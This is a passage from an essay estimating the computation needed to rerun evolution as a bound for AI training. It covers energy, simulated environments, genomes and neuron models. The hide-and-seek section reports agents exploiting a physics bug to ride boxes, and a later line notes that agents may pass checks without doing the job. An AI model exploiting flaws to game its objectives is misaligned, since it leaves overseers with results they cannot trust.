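|---|---|---|
| The human line since chimpanzees | 10 million human brains for 6 million years | 2×10^36 |
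| The human line since the first neurons | A billion mouse-like brains for 600 million years | 2×10^37 |
| All animals, by synapses | Cotra's 10^21 worms | 10^41 |
| All animals, by neurons | Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 very simple neurons | 3×10^44 |
| All animals, with cell chemistry | Cotra's worms at 10^9 FLOP/s each | 10^46 |
| All single-celled life | One FLOP per second for each cell | 5×10^47 |

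The most sensible upper limit on the computation needed to rerun evolution counts all animals, because that total includes the dead ends that a search without hindsight would also have to explore. Cotra's 10^41 is a reasonable figure for their brains alone, but it is too low as an upper limit if the chemistry inside cells contributed something that a simulation can't replace with a simple rule.

### Running it in four months

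Four months is about 10^7 seconds, so performing 10^41 FLOP in that time requires 10^34 FLOP/s. Nvidia's B200, a common AI chip, performs about 2×10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training and draws about a kilowatt, which gives 2×10^12 FLOP per joule. A reasonable estimate for a whole data centre is 10^12 FLOP per joule, because cooling and networking also use power and chips spend some of their time waiting for data.

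According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 draws a little under a gigawatt. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, a gigawatt gives 10^21 FLOP/s. Repeating evolution's computation in months would therefore take ten trillion such data centres. A single one would need three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

The energy required is 10^41 divided by 10^12, or 10^29 joules. Earth would take 25,000 years to receive that much from the Sun. To finish in four months, the machines would need about 80,000 times the power the planet absorbs from sunlight.

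Most of this comes from the four-month deadline. All the animals in Cotra's estimate together perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Matching that speed with current chips would take 10,000 one-gigawatt data centres, which would use about three times as much electricity as the world generates. That would be a huge project, but at least on the scale of things people build. At that speed, the computation would take 600 million years, and finishing it in four months would require running almost two billion times faster.

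More chips can't provide all of that speed. They can simulate more animals at once, but generations still have to run one after another. At nearly two billion times the speed of life, one second of an animal's life would have to be simulated in about half a nanosecond, roughly one clock cycle of a modern chip. No chip can properly update even a worm's nervous system in one cycle. A rerun in months would therefore need far fewer generations than evolution had, or much shorter lives.

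The laws of physics are less of an obstacle than present technology. If each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, as Erdil allows, Landauer's minimum energy for 10^41 FLOP at room temperature is between 3×10^22 and 3×10^23 joules, which Earth receives from the Sun in three days to four weeks. Chips would have to become between 300,000 and three million times more efficient to reach that minimum. Reducing the computation by a given factor would save as much energy as improving chip efficiency by the same factor. If a better search saved ten orders of magnitude, the remaining 10^31 FLOP would keep 1,000 one-gigawatt data centres busy for four months at current chip efficiency.

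## What it would cost to simulate the environment

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers the animals' brains but not the world they lived in. Sempere objects that neurons fire in response to what an animal sees, smells or bumps into, so working out what the neurons did requires simulating the animal's surroundings too. He compares this to AlphaGo, where the computer had to keep track of the Go board as well as run the network. Tracking a Go board takes almost no arithmetic, but simulating a planet might take a lot, and Sempere thinks the estimate could be off by many orders of magnitude.

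Sempere gives two reference points for the computing power needed to simulate an environment. The low one is Minecraft, a video game set in a world made of blocks, which needs a home computer capable of about 5×10^11 FLOP/s. The high one is a simulation of the whole Earth, as precise as scientists' current simulations of the atmosphere. Sempere mentions a £1.2 billion supercomputer for atmospheric simulation that runs at 6×10^16 FLOP/s. Simulating everything below the atmosphere would take additional computing power.

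Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals from this range. Running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would take 5×10^27 FLOP. Their upper estimate, based on an older atmospheric model run on a Japanese supercomputer called the Earth Simulator, is 4×10^29 FLOP. Cotra's figure for brains is 250 billion times larger than this upper estimate. Sempere's newer supercomputer, running for a billion years, would perform about six billionths of Cotra's total.

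So the objection fails if a weather model is detailed enough. But the model on the Earth Simulator divided the planet into squares about 10 kilometres wide, and an animal could spend its whole life inside one of them. Halving the width of the squares makes four times as many, and the model also has to advance in time steps half as long, so the computation rises about eightfold. If the layers of air become thinner in proportion, it rises sixteenfold. The original model needed 4×10^16 FLOP for each simulated day, or about 5×10^11 per simulated second, which gives these rough figures:

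| Width of each square | FLOP per simulated second, same layers of air | FLOP per simulated second, thinner layers too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 5×10^11 | 5×10^11 |
| 10 m | 5×10^20 | 5×10^23 |
| 1 m | 5×10^23 | 5×10^27 |
| 1 cm | 5×10^29 | 5×10^35 |

All the brains in Cotra's estimate together perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Simulating the air alone would take more than that once the squares were somewhere between five metres and 40 centimetres wide. Nobody would need to model the whole atmosphere that finely, but the table shows how quickly the computation required grows with the level of detail.

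Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with Sempere, suggested that an extra 10% would be within the precision of Cotra's model, a factor of ten would be a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster. Sempere couldn't say which applies, and he recommended only small changes to people's forecasts.

### Does the network or its world take more computation?

Cotra's formula for training computation has no term for the environment, because she expects running the network to take far more arithmetic than running whatever it learns from. This is clearly true of text, images and recorded video, which a computer only has to read from storage. She also thinks that some abstract mathematical worlds could take very little computation to run and still be rich enough for extremely intelligent agents.

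She is less sure about simulated worlds with complex physics or other creatures. Her evidence in 2020 was that programs playing video games used roughly as much computation as the games. Those programs played far from perfectly, so developers could use larger networks in the same games, which would reduce the games' share of the total computation. If training requires several agents, copies of one network can play all of them.

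This argument is reasonable for ordinary training but weaker for a rerun of evolution, since nobody has shown that a mind can evolve in a video game. Recorded data can't fully replace a simulated world either. In a simulation, an agent can push a rock and see what happens, but a recording shows the result only if someone happened to push a similar rock. Recording the result of every choice an agent might make would be impractical.

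### A computer for every ten metres

One reader of Sempere's post calculated how much computation the environment could use without noticeably changing such a rough estimate. If the brains take 10^25 FLOP/s, the environment could take another 4×10^24. Earth's surface is 5×10^14 square metres, so that allows 8×10^9 FLOP/s per square metre. A 10-by-10-metre square would have 8×10^11, or roughly 10^12, which is somewhat more than Minecraft's recommended hardware provides. The reader thought this was probably enough for a very detailed physics simulation.

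The computation allowed for the environment looks much less generous when divided among the worms. Cotra's 10^21 worms work out at 200 million in each of those squares, so each worm's share is only about 4,000 FLOP/s for simulating the soil, the bacteria it eats and everything else it touches. Allowing a graphics card of 10^11 FLOP/s for every worm would take 10^32 FLOP/s in total and raise Cotra's estimate from 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP.

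The reader doubted that the worms mattered much and preferred to divide the computation among about 10 billion human-sized animals. Each would then have about 4×10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics. But the worms supply all the brain activity in Cotra's total, so it's odd to count their brains and then allot almost no computation to their environment. A programmer who can ignore the worms should also remove their brains from the total.

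Other suggestions in the calculation for saving computation are to use a smaller planet or to simulate in detail only the places where animals are. Sempere replied that the boundaries would be hard to handle because animals and objects would cross from one square of the simulated world to the next, though the world could be a set of separate rooms instead. He also worried about keeping the world consistent. If the computer stops simulating a forest when the last animal leaves, it has to store the forest or work out later what should have changed, so doing less arithmetic uses more memory.

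Weather models already split the planet into parts and pass values between neighbouring ones, so boundaries alone would not rule out a simulation. But passing values takes time, and a four-month rerun allows only half a nanosecond for each simulated second. Light travels 15 centimetres in that time, so computers in different racks could not exchange even one message per simulated second. Sempere raised this worry about running time, and the reader agreed that such delays would stretch a rerun to dozens of years at least, even with enough computing power. The reader didn't think this mattered, because the calculation was only meant to show how much arithmetic would be enough.

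Another participant pointed out that simulated worlds may not become cheaper as fast as learning does. A learner that needs half as much experience also needs half as much simulation, so both costs fall together. But if researchers make the network cheaper to run, the environment still costs the same. Suppose the environment starts at 40% of the cost of the network, and the cost of running the network halves every year. After ten years, the environment would cost about 400 times as much as the network.

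### How rich the world has to be

Sempere proposed first finding the least detailed world in which selection could still produce intelligence, then working out how much computation it would take to run. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the first step and five on the second, and gave up on both. One idea was to simulate only as much detail as human senses can perceive. That would leave out microorganisms, which animals can't see but which may have influenced how intelligence evolved. They also summarise a review by Jennifer Lin, who adds that a rerun of evolution needs simulated bodies, with senses and limbs, to connect the brains to the world. Lin thinks simulating the whole environment could take a significant fraction of the computation but doesn't estimate how much.

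Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. They expect an artificial world to work better if it is designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem solving rather than very fast reflexes or excellent eyesight. Testing competence might also take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life. They point out that AI programs already develop in very abstract settings, such as simple games and theorem provers. Simulating everything down to the smallest particles would take far more computation than is feasible, but they see no good reason to require that much detail.

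A sceptic can accept all of this as engineering advice and still deny that it justifies using evolution's computation as an upper limit. Evolution succeeded in the real world, and nobody knows whether selection would succeed in a designed one. A designer who left out something important might not find out until after a very long run. Ahuja and Schmidt similarly argue that once the world is a smaller, invented one, the estimate rests on speculation about what evolution could have managed with, rather than on what it needed.

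I think the sceptic is right about the upper limit, but the objection applies only to people who want to rely on that limit. A developer willing to take a risk can first try simulated worlds that need little compute.

### Experiments with richer worlds

In 2021, Agrim Gupta and colleagues at Stanford University evolved simulated bodies with jointed limbs in three environments. Each body had to learn to control itself from scratch. One population lived on flat ground, another on hills, steps and rubble, and a third had to push a box to a target across similar rough ground. A typical run tested about 4,000 bodies over some ten generations on 1,152 processors, and each body had 5 million steps to learn. When the researchers gave the evolved bodies eight new tasks, those from the most demanding environment generally learned them better than those from flat ground. Later generations also learned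 faster, although selection had rewarded only performance at the end of training.

This is good evidence that a harder environment can produce better learners. But the evidence concerns bodies, and ten generations is very little evolution, so it doesn't show whether even more complicated terrain would eventually lead to better reasoning.

*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes experiments at Harvard's Kempner Institute that varied the size of the world instead. The world was a grid of squares with food, water and obstacles. One version had 1,024 squares on each side and 10,000 agents. Each agent had a small neural network that changed only through random mutation when the agent reproduced. The agents received no reward and learned nothing during their lives.

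In some worlds, food and water were far apart, and agents with good senses, such as a built-in compass, evolved to make long trips between sea and land. This happened reliably in large worlds. In small ones, useful behaviour sometimes appeared and then died out, because of bad luck early on or because a harmful mutation spread. Aaron Walsman, who led the work, says a larger population is less likely to be wiped out before anything interesting can become established. A larger world therefore helped by protecting the population, which is different from adding detail to each square.

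These simulations ran on single graphics processors, and the team is now spreading them over several. Walsman says he doesn't know whether a virtual octopus or bird requires an enormous world or only a small, well-designed one, but he would like to find out. Sempere disagrees with Shulman and Bostrom on a very similar question.

Another way to enrich a simulated world without much more computation is to let its agents build things. *JaxLife* (2024) describes a simulator in which agents controlled by neural networks can program parts of their surroundings. These parts can in principle carry out any computation, so the agents can make an almost unlimited range of things even though the simulator doesn't model chemistry or realistic physics. The agents evolved simple forms of communication, farming and tool use. These fall far short of human technology, and inventions can still be hard to find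 in a world that allows them.

### Opponents and new tasks

Other agents can make a simple world harder without extra scenery. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained teams to play hide-and-seek in rooms with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move. Each side's progress created a new problem for the other, much as happens between predators and prey in nature. Reaching this last stage took 132 million rounds, which the computers ran in 34 hours.

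The seekers later found that they could stand on a box and ride it across the room. This worked only because the simulator let agents push themselves forward even when their feet were off the floor. More training can make this problem worse by giving agents more chances to find errors in the simulated physics. Such errors need not stop intelligence from evolving, but what the agents learn may be of little use outside the simulation. Robot developers have the same problem when they train robots in simulation.

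The researchers reported six main stages of strategy, which is a lot for such a simple environment, but a room of boxes and ramps offers only so much to discover. DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, addressed this limit by generating new games during training and choosing ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. The last generation of agents played about 700,000 games in 4,000 different worlds. They could then do reasonably well at many games they had never practised, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Although the games varied widely, they all involved moving around and handling simple objects.

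None of these systems has kept producing new abilities as evolution did. They may need longer runs or richer worlds, but the experiments don't yet show which. Ben Laurie worked on a Google experiment in which self-copying programs arose from random code. According to PC Gamer, he thinks that adding predators and prey and running it for much longer would take more computation than is practical.

### Worlds that a network has learned

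A neural network can learn to generate a simulated world, so a programmer doesn't have to write it by hand. Clark describes one example in *Import AI 384*, a 2024 Google system called GameNGen. Google trained one network to play the video game *Doom*, then used recordings of its play to train a second network to generate the game in real time in response to a player's actions. A network that predicts what will happen next in this way is called a world model.

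When people can already program a world, a learned model of it takes much more computation to run than the program does. GameNGen's learned version of *Doom* produced about 20 frames a second on one of Google's AI chips, which can perform more than 10^14 operations a second. The original game ran on home computers of 1993, which performed tens of millions. World models are more attractive for places that nobody knows how to program, such as a busy kitchen, because they can learn from video. Video records the results of real physics, so developers get some of those results without computing the physics themselves, much as a language model gets some of the results of human evolution from text.

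If each of 10 billion large animals had its own learned world running at 10^15 FLOP/s, these worlds would together take 10^25 FLOP/s, which would only double Cotra's total. But the animals would have to share one world to compete, and current systems are poor at simulating shared worlds. Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, could turn a written description into a world that a user could explore at 24 frames a second, but DeepMind listed interaction between several independent agents as an unsolved problem. Its worlds also stayed consistent for only a few minutes, while selection would need a world that stays consistent for many lifetimes.

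Shorter tasks are more promising. In September 2025 DeepMind researchers described Dreamer 4, an agent that trained inside a learned model of Minecraft and never practised in the game itself. In a small share of its attempts, it then found diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Skills can thus carry over from a learned model to the original. But the original here was also a computer game, with simple and completely regular rules, and the model had learned from recordings of people who already knew how to play.

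### Environments for language models

Most of the environments that companies now build for language models don't simulate physics. The agent works with a code repository, a search engine or a simulated office program, and the computer checks the result. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3.2 model on about 85,000 tasks of this general kind, including tasks from more than 1,800 environments that other AI agents had generated.

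Cotra's expectation holds easily here. V3.2 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, at roughly two FLOP per parameter, so writing 50 tokens a second takes about 4×10^12 FLOP/s. One ordinary processor core, which is enough to run many small programs, performs 10^11 FLOP/s at most, so the environment adds a few per cent to the computation. Designing tasks and making sure that an agent can't pass the check without doing the job is often the larger expense.

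Skills also transfer more easily than they do from simulated physics, because a program that passes its tests in a practice environment is the same program outside it. DeepSeek found that training in the generated environments improved the model on separate tests of tool use, but training only on code and search did not. So variety helped, as it had in XLand, though this model had already learned from a vast amount of human text.

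Simulating the environment takes still more computation when a task involves other people. To practise running a three-month project, an agent needs colleagues who answer questions and customers who change their minds. Other language models can play these parts, but ten of them, each as large as the agent and just as active, would take ten times as much computation as the agent. Cotra's suggestion of using copies of one network helps if all the copies learn from the experience. If only one does, the environment again takes most of the computation.

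## How much biological and developmental detail is needed

Because selection acts on genomes, anyone who reran evolution would have to simulate the growth of every animal's brain and body or find a shortcut. They would also have to decide how much of what happens inside each neuron to include. Either choice can change the total computation by several orders of magnitude.

### From genome to brain

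Nearly every cell in an embryo carries the same genes. Cells become different because they switch on different genes, depending on their ancestry and chemical signals from their neighbours. Some become neurons, which come in hundreds of types, each with a typical shape and mix of ion channels (pores that let electric current through the cell's membrane). Young neurons move into position and grow long fibres called axons, which follow chemical trails to other parts of the brain. Molecules on the surfaces of the axon and the cells it meets help determine where synapses form. Many cells share these molecules, so a change to one gene can alter millions of connections.

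Neurons start firing before they have much to respond to. A newborn mouse keeps its eyes shut for about two weeks, and during that time waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retinas. Neighbouring cells fire together, and synapses tend to strengthen between cells that fire together, so the waves sharpen the map of connections from the eye to the brain. When researchers disrupt the waves, the map is less precise. After the eyes open, the mouse's own experience continues to refine it.

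Genes may also influence what a brain learns first. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, suggest that an area for recognising faces could begin with a crude built-in template, such as two dots above a line, and then learn finer distinctions from whatever matches it. A duckling similarly forms a template of its parent, which it can then use as a goal while it learns other skills. If brains develop like this, a programmer who copied only the final wiring rules would miss part of what evolution produced.

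Simulating all this chemistry could take more computation than running the finished brain. Allowing a million FLOP/s for each of 10^11 cells during nine months of pregnancy would come to 2×10^24 FLOP, twice Cotra's figure for a lifetime of thought. The figure of a million FLOP/s is arbitrary, and a good shortcut could greatly reduce it.

### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome's 750 megabytes are six billion bits, two for each of its roughly three billion letters.

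A complete list of the brain's wiring would have to name the target of every synapse. Picking one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing 10^14 synapses would take 3.7×10^15 bits, and 10^15 synapses would take ten times as many. The list would be between 600,000 and 6 million times too long to fit in the genome. Most connections are local, but even if every target were one of 10,000 nearby neurons, naming it would take 13 bits, and the list would still be over 200,000 times too long.

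Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Small animals don't have it.

| Animal | Genome (bits) | List of the wiring (bits) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2×10^8 | 9×10^4 | The genome is over 2,000 times larger |
| Fruit fly | 4×10^8 | 9×10^8 | The list is about twice as large |
| Human | 6×10^9 | 4×10^15 to 4×10^16 | The list is 600,000 to 6 million times as large |

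The worm's figure allows one bit for every possible pair of its 302 neurons, and the fly's allows 17 bits for each of about 50 million synapses in its central brain. The worm's genome could specify every connection, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A mammal's genome can only hold rules that apply to many neurons at once. A simple rule, such as connecting each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, produces a grid of any size. *Lost in translation* concludes from similar arithmetic that much of the brain's functional structure must differ from person to person.

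### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Zador argues that animals do well soon after birth because their brains start with highly structured wiring, not because they have better learning algorithms than engineers do. One question-answering system he cites trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect as many answers, and most of what children see has no label. He doubts that an undiscovered way of learning without labels could explain the whole difference, because spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, when they have had almost no time to learn.

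His best example is the deer mouse. Closely related species dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. So the pups can't have learned the design from the adults who raised them.

Zador also explains why selection should favour such abilities. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and a rival starts at 50% and takes a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month. Learning is useful when the surroundings change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Often what is innate helps the animal learn. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, which suggests that the ability to make maps is innate even though each map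 is learned.

Zador recognises that people fit this argument less well than spiders do, because they spend so long learning. It is also hard to separate what is innate in a newborn from what it has already learned through spontaneous activity or experience in the womb. But his argument requires only that a newborn brain be far from a random network. Training a network usually starts from random parameters, so he says "supervised evolution" would describe it about as accurately as "supervised learning". Buckman makes the same point by comparing gradient descent with evolution.

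Zador goes too far when he predicts that only a machine with a brain-like structure can match human intelligence. In 2019 he judged that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since become far better than a four-year-old at many tasks that need language and reasoning, and their designers did not copy the brain's wiring rules.

### Compressing a network into a small genome

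Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and a colleague (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of rules can encode a skill. In their experiment on handwritten digits, each neuron in an ordinary network had a label of ten zeros and ones, representing the molecules on a real neuron's surface. A second, much smaller network played the part of the genome. It took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. They applied it to every pair in turn to set the main network's weights.

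The researchers trained the main network briefly on a task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They restarted the main network from the small network's imperfect copy and repeated the cycle, 500 times for the digits. Finally, they tested the main network with the weights the small one had generated, without further training.

| Task | Weights in main network | Compression | Performance before learning | After ordinary training |
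|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 640,000 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 640,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |
| *BeamRider*, a video game | 3.3 million | About 3,500-fold | Close to the trained score | – |
| Running with a simulated cheetah | – | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score | – |

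Guessing would give 10% accuracy in the first three rows. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, accuracy fell to 10%, so performance depended on which neurons the weights connected.

These compression factors are far below the 600,000 or more that a human brain requires. Larger networks may compress further, because the length of a neuron's label grows much more slowly than the number of neurons. Ordinary networks are also so redundant that engineers can often delete 90% of the weights with little loss, so the first factor of ten is not surprising.

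Compression seems to have had some benefits beyond saving space. The ordinary cheetah often learned odd ways to move, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back, while the compressed one ran normally. The compressed one also adapted much faster when gravity increased by 50%. Zador suspects that a small genome helps animals in the same way, by favouring simple rules that work in many situations. Genomes can be larger, since the marbled lungfish's is about 40 times the size of a human's.

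But the compressed networks did not learn their own task faster. On the photographs, they started with a higher score and then improved along the same curve as the others. Their learning transferred to new tasks only sometimes. Weights compressed from photographs helped as much as a full copy in learning to read house numbers, but weights compressed from digits slightly slowed learning to recognize clothes. The experiments therefore show that a short code can hold an innate skill, but they are much weaker evidence that it can hold a better general way of learning, which Sutskever thinks people have.

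A shortcut for development might also take little computation. Setting one weight in the digit network takes about 2,000 FLOP. At that rate, setting 10^14 synapses would take 2×10^17 FLOP, as much as a brain performs in about three minutes. A realistic rule would need more, and it would also have to determine which of the 10^22 possible pairs of neurons to connect.

### Is a short code easy to find?

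Because the genome is small, the innate part of intelligence may also be small, and engineers might find an equivalent with far less computation than evolution used. But it may be small because selection packed it densely, with every part affecting many others, which would make a good version very hard to find.

A genome's length alone doesn't determine how hard it is to find. A 256-bit encryption key takes up only 32 bytes, but no computer could find it by guessing, because a nearly correct key is no better than a completely wrong one. Genomes differ because selection improved them gradually, but nobody knows how many small improvements were available at each stage. Shuvaev and colleagues don't answer the question either, because they used gradient descent to find a good large network and then compressed it, whereas an animal can't write what it has learned back into its genes.

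Genomes may be easier to improve than a densely packed code. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023), a doctoral thesis in neuroscience, compares evolution with engineering. Engineers build machines from separate parts with standard connections so that they can improve one part without redesigning the rest. Organisms built this way should adapt faster, so selection may favour them over the long run. Beniaguev presents this as a hunch that motivates his research, and he has not measured how separate the parts of a genome are.

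Cotra's genome anchor puts a number on the optimistic conclusion. She estimates that an ordinary network able to transform the economy would have about 3×10^14 parameters. The genome anchor supposes that 7.5×10^8 would be enough, one for each byte of the genome, although running the system would take as much computation as before, 10^16 FLOP/s. It also supposes that developers have to select for something evolution selected for, such as learning quickly, and that one test of this takes about as long as a generation. Her range for a test is one to 32 years, with about five years, or 1.6×10^8 seconds, in the middle. With one test per parameter, the total is

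10^16 FLOP/s × 1.6×10^8 seconds × 7.5×10^8 tests ≈ 10^33 FLOP.

Cotra's full calculation estimates the number of tests from trends in existing networks and gives a median of about 3×10^33 FLOP. This is 30 million times less than her figure for evolution but six million times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Byrnes would expect a much lower total, because he compares the genome to code that people write and doesn't think they need hundreds of millions of full tests to write it.

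Cotra writes that one way the genome anchor could be right is if researchers designed a system with as few parameters as the anchor assumes. She is quite sceptical, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per second, compared with 1 to 100 each time an ordinary network runs. Researchers would need to understand how genes code for a brain, or invent something equally good. She adds that gradient descent might not work well on such a system, and that if the design were easy, somebody would already have used it to save money.

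The other possibility is that developers train an ordinary large network, and the genome only indicates how many of the long tests they need. Cotra finds this more plausible but still doubts it. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by the same reasoning, training a fairly small network to pick up new video games within an hour should have cost only about $2.25 million, but as of 2020 nobody had managed it.

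That last reason is now somewhat weaker. In 2023 DeepMind described an agent that trained on a huge variety of tasks in XLand and could then work out unfamiliar ones about as quickly as people do. But the new tasks came from the same family as the training tasks, and one success doesn't show that the number of bytes in a genome correctly measures how much training it takes to become capable of learning this quickly.

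*Complex computation from developmental priors* notes that researchers have not yet discovered powerful network designs systematically by imitating evolution. So there is no good evidence that a search could find the innate part with little compute, even though that part is small enough to fit on a compact disc.

### Detail inside the neuron

A simulation also needs a model of each neuron. The models in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate vary by a factor of millions in the computation they need, depending on how closely they simulate the currents through ion channels and the voltages in the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. Carlsmith gives 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s for an "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold.

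| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | Human brain (FLOP/s) | A 32-year lifetime (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^14 | 10^23 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 10^4 | 10^15 | 10^24 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 10^6 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^20 to 10^21 | 10^29 to 10^30 |

Even with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, simulating a human brain for a lifetime would take less computation than Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. If each neuron were modeled with many compartments, the simulation would take at least 200 times as much computation as Grok 4.

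AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that rise from 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons to 10^25 for a simulation that includes the cells' metabolism. In an informal poll at a workshop on copying whole brains into computers, most participants thought the necessary level of detail lay between these two. But copying a particular person's brain may need more detail than matching what brains can do, and Carlsmith suspects that the participants were not a representative group of experts.

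The best-known evidence for complex neurons comes from a 2021 study by Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, which is also a chapter of the thesis. They gave random inputs to a detailed simulation of a neuron from the fifth layer of the cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match it well. A seven-layer version explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Carlsmith estimates that running this network takes 2×10^10 FLOP/s. Running one for every neuron in the brain would take 2×10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his central figure.

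Most of the complexity came from one kind of receptor at the synapses, called NMDA. The current through it depends on the local voltage as well as the incoming signal, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch can strengthen each other. When the researchers removed these currents from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

The study shows that this neuron can do more than add up its inputs, but a large network may be an inefficient way to imitate it. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell with a purpose-built model that had fewer than 10,000 parameters. Using each parameter once a millisecond would take about 2×10^7 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what the large network needs. Both models were also matched to a simulation with random inputs, not to a living neuron performing its normal function.

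Carlsmith reports an argument from Dario Amodei, who advised on his study, that dendrites can't add very much computation. Dendrites branch like trees, and each branch can combine only the inputs that reach it. Suppose a simple neuron uses 1,000 FLOP to add up 1,000 inputs and ten more to determine whether to fire. Grouping the inputs into ten branches that each do a similar ten-FLOP calculation raises the total from 1,010 to only 1,120 FLOP. However, Carlsmith's low estimates count computation only when a signal arrives, perhaps once a second at each synapse. If the branches need updating every millisecond, a neuron with a hundred of them could require a hundred times as much computation.

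Experts disagree about how much of this the brain uses. Several experts Carlsmith consulted thought a few branches per neuron would be enough, and one was sceptical of the argument from tree structure. One study recorded dendrites in living rats firing five to ten times as often as the cell body, and because energy is scarce, this suggests the firing has a function. However, Marblestone's intuition in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* is that knowing more about the biophysics will explain how brains assemble themselves but won't change estimates of their capacity by orders of magnitude. He points to a small nerve cluster in crustaceans whose rhythms Hodgkin–Huxley models explain very well.

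The success of artificial networks gives some support to the lower estimates. Their units are even simpler than an integrate-and-fire neuron, and developers compensate by using more of them. This works if the goal is to match a brain's abilities rather than copy it. It is less clear whether complicated neurons help people learn from so little data.

Extra detail could also make gradient descent less useful. In *Evolutionary algorithms as an alternative to backpropagation for supervised training*, Hazelden, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to train a realistic neuron and a small network of them. The voltage changes so abruptly in each spike that backpropagation often became unstable, especially over long periods. They could still train the network by making random changes to its parameters and seeing which ones helped, but this usually takes many more trials. Realistic neurons may therefore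 require more computation per trial and more trials.

### Testing the models on worms and flies

Once biologists have mapped a whole nervous system, they can build a simulation with the same wiring and see how it behaves. They published such a map for the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm can do. The map shows where the synapses are but not how strong they are, and worm neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread outside the synapses.

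In December 2024 a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutions described BAAIWorm, a simulation of 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in a soft body. It reproduced one behaviour, a zigzag movement towards an attractive target. The neurons had many compartments, and their shapes and wiring came from real worms. But the wiring alone did not produce the movement. The team also had to adjust the connection strengths until the simulated activity resembled recordings, and it fitted the link from neurons to muscles separately.

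A fruit-fly model with much simpler neurons did surprisingly well. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, as identical integrate-and-fire units. At 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, that takes about 10^9 FLOP/s, which any home computer can provide. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model correctly predicted which other neurons help start feeding and identified a known antenna-cleaning circuit.

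Shiu and colleagues gave their model the wiring map, a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases, and one overall setting for synapse strength. They also chose which sensory neurons to switch on. The model had no body and did not learn, so it reproduced only the path from taste to motor neuron, not a fly eating. The result is still good evidence that some innate behaviour depends much more on the wiring than on what happens inside each cell.

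Another 2024 model, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, combined real wiring with gradient descent. It covered 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system. All neurons of one type shared the same properties, which left fewer than a thousand unknown numbers. The researchers set these by training the network to detect motion in videos. Its neurons then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies, although the training had used no recordings from flies. So with the wiring known, training on a suitable task supplied much of the missing detail.

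Simulations of a fly's whole body have advanced separately. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a simulated fly that walks and flies realistically, but its controllers were ordinary artificial neural networks trained to imitate the recorded movements of real flies.

All the models with real wiring start from what evolution and development have already produced, so they provide little evidence about how hard it would be to find that wiring by search. They also don't test the cortical neurons that Beniaguev and colleagues studied. The largest detailed wiring map of such neurons with recordings of their activity covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of its brain.

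## How much more efficient gradient descent is than selection

Without a wiring map to copy, researchers have to search for a good network, and the computation this takes depends on how much they learn from each test. In theory, gradient descent is hundreds of millions of times more efficient than selection for a network with a billion parameters, because it gets a correction for every parameter instead of a single offspring count. Measured differences are much smaller, and on some problems gradient descent has no advantage because nobody can compute the gradient.

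### The cost of finding a slope

The two-parameter network from the start of the report had *a* = 0.5, *b* = 3 and an error of 4. Someone who knew no calculus could find the slopes of the error by trial. Raising *a* by 0.01 lowers the error to 3.7636, which gives a slope of about −23.6, close to the exact −24. The same test on *b* gives −3.99, close to the exact −4.

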